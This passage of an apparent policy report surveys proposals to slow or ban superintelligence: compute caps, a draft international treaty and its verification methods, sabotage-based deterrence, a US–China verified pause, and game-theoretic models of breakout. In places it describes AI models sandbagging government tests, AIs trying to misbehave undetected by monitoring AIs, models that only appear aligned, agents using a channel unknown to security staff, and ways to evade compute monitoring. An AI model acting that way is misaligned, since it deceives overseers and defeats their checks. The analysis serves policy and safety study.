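The second option leaves 5% of compute for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would accidentally contribute as much again, for an effective total of 10%. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, so a company that used it to develop new capabilities would also be helping its rivals. Companies could not train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because either would let them get around the limit on capabilities work.

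Even if research is limited to a fixed share of a company's compute, the amount it gets will grow as the company's total compute grows. If a company had been spending half its compute on research, the rule would cut its research compute to a fifth of the former level. But if total compute grew 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, research compute would return to its old level in about two years. The government would have to keep tightening the shares, and the scheme provides for this by having officials measure the capabilities of internal models.

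The nine-month rule resembles Amodei's speed limit but allows only about 1.3 generations a year. The more AI contributed to research, the more the rule would slow development. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement is coming could therefore accept it, since they would expect it to have little effect. The rule would also let the public use new models before those models began helping to build their successors.

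The risk cap is the option the AI Futures Project would ideally choose, because a company could move faster by becoming safer. Its example is alarming all the same. Three companies, each running a 1% risk every month for 18 months, would together produce a total risk of:

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 0.42

That is close to the proposal's assumed 40% chance of an AI takeover with the cap in place, compared with 75% at full speed. If the same period lasted three years, a constant cap would permit a total risk of 66%. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as development slows, or the extra time could increase the total risk. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its figure is enormous by the standards of aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

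### Recognising a forbidden model

Regulators can count the operations in a planned training run, but they can test a model's abilities only after it exists. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Sanders believes, a ban that applied only to the finished system might come too late. The compute threshold and the restrictions on weaker systems would have to prevent anyone from building it.

Amodei's testing and pacing principles depend on expert judgement about each model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who work at the AI Futures Project, replied the day he published his essay that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The same objection applies to their own organisation's risk cap, which would rely on outside experts to estimate the danger of systems that do not yet exist.

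Compute shares and a model's age are easier to check, though neither measures danger directly. A company might also train its models to do badly on the government's tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks and looking for a suspicious jump in its scores. Auditors could do this only with deep access to the company, so regulators could hardly enforce the other rules without embedded evaluators, even though the evaluators would not stop anything by themselves.

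### The White House accord and the new Congress

President Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it does not require the companies to train AI more slowly.

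His formal policy is consistent with this. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, which the Sanders–Casar bill would introduce. Since June, developers have been able to voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The midterm elections improved the prospects for regulation much more than for a ban. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat did. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if all members voted, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in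 the Senate.

S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 were still in committee in November and will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda from the first day. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. But Democrats had not even agreed on which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, had left open the possibility of a special panel, which some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against to protect their own authority.

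More modest bills have a better chance of passing. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were preparing one. In October, three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The next Congress is more likely to pass something like Amodei's first three principles than his last two, because testing and access cost the companies less than waiting does.

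### Public opinion

In an October column for The Atlantic, Sanders cited figures on American public opinion: 91% think AI needs safeguards, 74% distrust the heads of AI companies and 73% worry that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Inshe TV's account of the column does not include the pollster, question or sample. Support for safeguards also does not establish support for prison sentences for developers.

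The Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a prohibition, published a survey of 2,000 American adults around the time of its 2025 Statement, with more direct questions about superhuman AI. In the survey, 64% thought nobody should develop such AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. Because the 64% combines people who want proof of safety first with people who would never accept superintelligence, the result supports the Statement better than it supports a permanent ban.

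More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said that AI and data centres had been a major factor in their choice of candidate. This is better evidence that the subject affects elections, but because the poll grouped AI with data centres, the result also includes people whose main worry was their electricity bill.

### Data-centre limits as a physical brake

Voters have already restricted data centres in many places. About 45 local measures were on ballots in November, and roughly 33 restrictive ones passed, according to figures from Tom's Hardware that Landes cites. The main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. States may go further, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments and many of their candidates had promised to deal with data centres.

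A local ban usually sends the developer elsewhere. This delays the company, but it reduces national capacity only if so many places refuse that suitable land and power run short. Companies can also answer the most common complaints by paying for their own electricity, and the White House has already collected voluntary pledges to do so. This opposition could therefore fade even if people remain just as worried about superintelligence.

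A national moratorium would be harder to avoid. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Compliance would be simple to check, because inspectors can see a building site far more easily than a training run. However, developers could keep training in existing buildings, install better chips and move compute from customers to research. The effect would be closer to the frozen-spending example, in which a milestone two years away takes roughly four to six years, than to a halt. The moratorium would also hurt hospitals and banks that need ordinary computing.

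### China, incumbents and work abroad

The most common objection is that China would continue. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies also slows the Chinese ones that copy or steal their work, which fits ChinaTalk's estimate. This is a good argument for a slowdown of a year or so, but not for a permanent ban, because Chinese developers could eventually proceed on their own. Sanders and Casar accept this in part, since their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. In early 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they would support slowing down or pausing if other countries did the same.

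Critics also expect incumbents to write the rules, and Amodei's testing scheme would give companies many chances to influence the people who judge them. This criticism applies less to the Sanders–Casar bill, because the largest developers have the most to lose from it. But the bill's compute threshold would still protect them from new competitors during the pause, since they could keep selling their existing models while nobody else could train a rival.

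The third worry is that research would move abroad and the United States would lose its benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF (2026), calls the proposed ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Existing models would still provide some of those benefits, but a long pause would delay others, and the delay would harm some sick people. Researchers could emigrate within months. Frontier training would take longer to move, because it needs a willing host country, large data centres and chips whose export the American government can restrict. The campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries on similar bans, including one proposed in Britain, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. None of these bans would stop a government that saw an American ban as its chance to catch up.

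## A treaty to halt superintelligence, and sabotage as the alternative

A ban in one country leaves developers everywhere else free to continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They have drafted a treaty that could bind the whole world for decades. A rival proposal relies on the threat that if one state tried to build superintelligence, others would sabotage the project.

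### What the draft agreement would require

The draft has 15 articles. In Article I, governments promise not to build superintelligence, not to let anyone under their jurisdiction build it, and not to allow work that brings it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

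Article III gives most of the power to the United States and China. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

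Article IV sets the limits on training.

| Planned training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

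Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In three days (259,200 seconds) the company can therefore do:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 259,200 ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ operations

The run passes 10²² operations in under three hours, so the company needs approval before it starts. With approval, it could train a new model for the full three days, since it would not reach the ban until the twelfth day. If it used the three days to improve an existing model instead, it would break the 10²³ limit on the second day. The limit for existing models is lower because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall those models, but they can prevent large improvements to them.

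The next three articles deal with chips. Under Article V, governments must register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners keep their chips and can go on running existing AI models. Large data centres stay where they are, but smaller clusters may have to move. Article VI extends monitoring to the chip factories and lets the council cap annual production. Article VII covers how the chips are used, and requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot determine.

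Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, improvements in manufacturing AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal. Under Article IX, an agency in each country tells researchers which work is restricted and punishes violators. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

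Article X protects whistleblowers, including by offering asylum, and allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. A government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If one party accuses another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council can then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

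Article XII allows a party to use force if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It may hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that has not joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone, and it may not annex territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

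Under the treaty, a challenge inspection needs consensus on the council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. But one country can attack on its own judgement, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. A government suspicious of its rival might therefore find it easier to justify sabotage under the treaty than to obtain an inspection.

The technical body tests approved models to see whether the treaty's limits are still low enough (Article XIII). The council can amend the treaty by consensus, with a review every three years (Article XIV). The treaty has no end date (Article XV). A country can leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. Other countries may still attack it if it then pursues superintelligence.

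Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

### How governments would check compliance

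*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one government could check on another that was actively trying to cheat. It focuses on chips because they are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. The table combines the paper's findings with the treaty's appendix on locating chips.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
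| Chip tracking, through sales records and factory monitoring | New chips and most large purchases of recent years | Smuggled and informally resold chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips at a suspected site, or missing chips at a declared one | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Sites with 10,000 H100s or more | Clusters of 100 or fewer |
| Checks on what chips are doing | Large training runs on declared chips | Anything on undeclared chips |
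| Spying and interviews | Secret projects with many staff | A few researchers with ordinary computers |
| Whistleblowers | Projects of any size, including banned research | Projects whose staff stay loyal or afraid |

New chips would be the easiest to track. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could follow everything that leaves them. Existing chips would be harder to track, partly because some have been smuggled. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. A secret project with just 1,000 of these, 1% of the lower figure, could reach the banned level of training in 12 days.

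Inspectors at a declared data centre need to distinguish training from inference. One promising method is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips answering users' questions exchange very little. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and slow external ones could still serve customers but would be inefficient as part of a larger training run. Limiting connections this way would need only small changes to existing equipment.

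Inspectors could also ask the operator for a log of everything its chips have done and repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results match. They would have to repeat it on computers that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. A third option is to attach a secure processor to each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

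Most of the methods in their report still need years of development. Until then, governments could station inspectors and cameras in data centres instead. Both have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and the International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide.

The treaty's timetable for finding clusters starts with the largest.

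| Cluster size (H100s) | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable leaves almost no room for delay, because authorities would have to find each cluster just before it could complete its first banned run. It also conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, including those the appendix expects to take two years. And it assumes that governments start locating chips before the treaty takes effect, though a dishonest government could use that time to hide some, as Scher acknowledged.

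### Would the agreement work if adopted now?

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. Algorithmic progress is the most obvious threat to that claim, because it would erode the treaty's limits as well as the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s now needs two years to reach the banned level. After three more years of algorithmic progress at the threefold annual rate they cite, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 27 days. To keep the same protection, governments would have to register individual H100s after about two and a half years, and eventually home computers.

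This is why the treaty restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea". They also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A completely different kind of AI might need so few chips that the limits on compute would no longer help.

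A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. The leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and only a few hundred may be critical to frontier development, so governments could keep track of most of them. But millions of people know the technical basics of AI, and a small group could work on new methods with ordinary computers. In his talk, Scher called this one of the plan's weak points and described his list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". The main hope is that most researchers want legal, paid work and would lose interest in a subject that nobody could fund or publish.

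An imperfect ban could still be useful. If it slowed algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the 27-fold improvement would take eight years instead of three. At 1.2-fold, it would take 18 years. Even then, if alignment researchers needed several decades, the treaty might fail before they had finished.

Dispersed training is another way around the limits. If 100 hidden clusters of 16 H100s could work together without losing efficiency, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week. The treaty makes this illegal because it counts chips that work together as one cluster, and it also bans research into improving the method. Ordinary internet connections would slow the clusters down. But Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to try dispersed training, and they consider progress in it one of the main difficulties for verification.

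The claim has also become harder to defend since 2025. The treaty lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues justified this partly by saying that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing AI research. By late 2026, METR believed that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration. A government could use such models to develop better algorithms in a declared data centre, and inspectors looking for training runs might see nothing unusual. OpenAI's experience in July is discouraging, because its own security staff did not know that its agents were using a message board.

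Scher anticipated this problem. If AI systems did most of the research, he said, inspectors would need to know what every capable model was working on, which is much harder than tracking people. The paper says that once such systems exist, governments must control inference as well as training. Yet when it appeared in conference proceedings in July, the abstract of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the claim of technical sufficiency unchanged. By their own reasoning, a treaty adopted in December 2026 would need stricter controls on existing models than the draft contains.

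The limits on compute would still matter, because researchers, human or artificial, have to test new methods, and any approved run above 10²² operations could use only listed techniques. Developers could also no longer scale up their training runs. The draft would therefore probably slow development a great deal, but that is a weaker claim than saying it would prevent superintelligence for decades.

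Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a treaty does not exist. They accept that the treaty would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as issuing joint declarations and sharing information about data centres. Scher compared the task with the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was around $10 billion, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make more than 70 times that in capital investments in 2026 alone.

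Another objection is that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers and concentrates computing power. Scher and colleagues reply that without the treaty, control of superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. That is a fair answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts it is coming would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

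Treaties are hard to enforce against a great power, whatever technology they cover. The draft cites American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for force, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. If the United States or China openly broke the AI treaty, the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. It would also have little time to decide, since breakout could be quick with data centres already built.

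### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think states would face that decision even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

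The only state with superintelligence might develop weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on promises that it would use the technology peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system, so they would have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expected such sabotage, none would have much to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

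MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack one another because each could destroy the other in return. But MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that it therefore does not need some of the usual conditions for deterrence. Nobody has to survive a first strike, and the victim of sabotage does not need to know who was responsible, because the risk of losing the project is enough to discourage states from pursuing it.

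The sabotage could range from covert interference through cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on this escalation ladder in advance so that a limited attack does not start a war. They also propose building data centres far from cities, distinguishing acceptable AI projects from threatening ones, and allowing AI-assisted inspections.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

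MAIM works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that most AI companies have poor security, so capable intelligence agencies can find out what happens inside them.

A data centre is much easier to see than the activity that MAIM is supposed to deter. The proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development fully autonomously. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI only assists. OpenAI's agents already do many of its shorter research tasks. If their share of the work kept rising, the company could cross the line without visibly changing its buildings. METR needed inside access to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its estimate was still very uncertain.

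Critics say the red lines are too vague, but supporters reply that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The analogy is imperfect because everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether a company's AI research had become fully autonomous.

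David Abecassis, who also helped to write MIRI's treaty, argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that better transparency would let states set earlier red lines. Earlier lines would be safer but harder to enforce, because few governments would risk a war over AI still clearly short of superintelligence.

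thezvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM also depends on common knowledge. Each state must be confident that another major power takes superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it, and that the action would either succeed or lead to total war. History gives reason for doubt, since North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. Superintelligence is also much harder to recognise than a bomb, and a government might prefer to tell itself that nothing serious was happening.

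Even successful sabotage may achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a well-resourced effort would delay a project by months, and thezvi doubts that even this delay is assured. Developers keep backups, and sabotage by humans may become less effective as AI systems do more of the work and checking.

Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues raise a problem with the incentives. A state that gives up its project loses the project, but so does a state that continues and suffers sabotage. Let V be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and C any further cost it suffers in that case. The state does better to give up only if:

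q × C > (1 − q) × V

If sabotage would only deprive a state of its project, the further penalty C is zero and the state always does better to try. If sabotage works 90% of the time, C must exceed one-ninth of V, the value of success, to deter the state. That is a large penalty when success might bring dominance over every other country.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can escalate step by step to make a project harder to continue, and that protecting it against sabotage takes resources away from research. A state that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions, which would justify a stronger response. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to manage a dangerous race, but it weakens the case for MAIM as a way to halt one.

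They also answer critics who fear that poor intelligence or a sudden breakthrough would provoke a mistaken attack. They say these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is partly right, since states could attack data centres without any such theory. But if governments adopted MAIM as policy, they would prepare more attacks and might find them easier to justify. Its supporters must therefore show that the agreed limits would outweigh this effect.

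### Would deterrence produce a stable halt?

At best, MAIM would stop development at a red line. States could keep improving AI until one of them approached it, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to build more AI chips at home. If everyone stopped at the line, development would halt, but every side would have very capable AI and the compute overhang would be growing. The treaty would stop progress much earlier, before AI could do most of the research.

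*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow AI development on both sides. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Anthropic and OpenAI were already moving in that direction in 2026, when both tightened their security. They had good reasons, but many of the measures that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But companies must stop criminals from stealing their models, so they can hardly leave them exposed for the sake of deterrence.

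Algorithmic progress would weaken MAIM too. As the compute needed for a dangerous project fell, a state could move the work to smaller sites that its rivals might not find. MAIM contains no general research ban to slow algorithmic progress, so deterrence would become less reliable each year unless states added one.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold off a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until states could move to a system with better verification. They also argue that rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. This makes MAIM more plausible as a way to enforce a treaty than as a substitute for one. A threat of sabotage is more credible when both sides have agreed on what is forbidden and inspectors can show that someone has broken the agreement.

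## A verified slowdown between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to combine mutual inspection with a threat of sabotage that both have agreed to in advance. Under its Plan A, published in July 2026, AI would keep improving slowly, stop for about five years at the level of the best human experts, and then advance to superintelligence. *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Without government action, the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030.

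### How Plan A would unfold

Plan A is a detailed story about the next 14 years. According to Axios' *First look*, six people wrote Plan A, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to slow down, and most other major countries join over the next year or two |
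| 2029–35 | AI improves gradually, under inspection |
| 2035 | Developers stop at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Development restarts and leads to superintelligence |

From 2029 both countries would declare their chips and let inspectors count them. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, but those that train models would publish logs of their work as it happened. Companies would have to reveal everything about their models except the weights. Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that rival companies and foreign governments would then notice dangerous research much sooner than auditors who visited once a month. Openness would also help other companies and countries catch up, which is an aim of the plan because it would make a monopoly on powerful AI less likely.

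By one estimate, large data centres hold about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

During the pause, companies could make as many copies of the permitted AI as they had chips to run, and robots would take over physical work. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Governments tax the growth and pay every citizen a dividend. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these projections are too optimistic but that the plan would still work with a much smaller boom (thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*).

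### Why stop at the level of top human experts

An AI at this level would match the best human in practically every profession, at lower cost and higher speed. Kokotajlo's main argument for stopping there is that people could still check its work. If a human expert can do the same task as the AI, the expert can describe correct behaviour, and engineers can test whether their monitoring catches incorrect behaviour. Above that level, nobody could be sure whether the AI was behaving correctly.

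The other argument is that AIs at this level could do most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would finish in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could finish in a few years.

Developers would first have to make the AIs honest. They would start by having AIs from different companies monitor one another while other AIs tried to misbehave undetected. Whenever one succeeded, engineers would fix the weakness it had exploited. Researchers would then use the extra time to remove training tasks that reward cheating, improve their tools for reading a model's internal processes, and redesign models to reason in plain language. Kokotajlo hopes that by the mid-2030s this would produce AIs that behave honestly in every situation anyone has been able to test.

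That would not guarantee the AIs' honesty in new situations, or the honesty of more capable AIs they designed. The AIs would use the pause to try to solve this harder problem, looking for mathematical proofs of safe behaviour or for new designs that people could understand from the ground up. If they failed, governments could extend the pause.

Researchers at MIRI expect the plan to fail earlier, when people approve AIs that only appear to be aligned. One of them, Nate Soares, thinks people working with such AIs would probably accept wrong answers and continue, though he can also imagine the attempt producing evidence that persuades leaders to stop development completely. The option of extending the pause is a weak answer to his objection, because governments would use it only if they knew the problem was still unsolved. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%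 even if governments adopt Plan A.

### What has to happen before 2029

Much of the equipment for verification does not exist yet. Engineers would need to build devices that restrict existing data centres to serving customers, and auditing tools that do not leak commercial or military secrets. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

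Governments also need to know where their own chips are. If smugglers have scattered chips around China without official records, Beijing could sincerely want an agreement and still be unable to prove that it had no secret project. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them, since badly enforced controls encourage smuggling.

The published scenario puts the international agreement before serious domestic regulation. After criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. He suggests one rule that would make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers, which he guesses would slow progress by 25–50%.

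### Why an honest pause shortens breakout time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that the leading country's position weakens during the agreement even if everyone obeys it. No model improves, so the lead stays the same size, but a rival that starts cheating in the second year can move much faster than one that starts in the first.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that advances both through its own research and by copying the leader. The leader wants to know the follower's breakout time, here the number of months a secret programme would need to reach the leader's frozen level. If the follower's own research went at a constant speed, breakout time would be:

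T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. A follower six months behind catches up in T = ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months, if copying closes 13.2% of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's own research. It takes longer than six months because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

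During the pause, G stays the same, but research speed, a, grows with the supply of chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. After 24 months, a country that cheated would have 16 times as much compute as at the start of the pause and do research four times as fast. Replacing a with 4a in the formula reduces breakout time to about 5.2 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the breakout, gives a breakout time of 8.61 months after a one-year pause and 5.74 months after a two-year pause.

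### The agreement as a game

Whether a shorter breakout time ruins the agreement depends on what each country would gain by cheating. In Gan's example, a country values survival at 1 and control of the future at 4, and in an open race it expects to win half of that control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

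| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond (B) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

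Monitoring changes the calculation. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme, and let w be the time available to respond, which is the breakout time if the other country can restart at once. Inspectors catch the cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only the racing payoff, R. Each country also pays for the monitoring at a rate of η for each unit of m, and it will sign only if cooperation still beats racing after that cost. Cooperation can therefore last only while some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions:

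(1/w) × ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most a country will accept. With the payoffs above, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan sets η at 27, so the upper limit is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 detections a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, the shortest response time at which the agreement works.

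| Month of the pause | Breakout time (months) | Detections needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing pays 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection. They reach that point at month 18.9.

The monitoring need not be very good. At every date in the table, a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. But at that detection rate, a government that cheats anyway, out of miscalculation or desperation, would succeed 68% of the time, so few rivals would feel safe.

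### What this means for a five-year pause

On these numbers, cooperation would break down less than a third of the way through Plan A's pause. Planning for a longer pause does not help. When Gan doubled the planned pause from three years to six in a version with slower AI development, the last workable date stayed at about month 19.

Better terms make cooperation last longer. If both countries commit to equal safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to at least month 31.8. If the cost doubles, the agreement never starts. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

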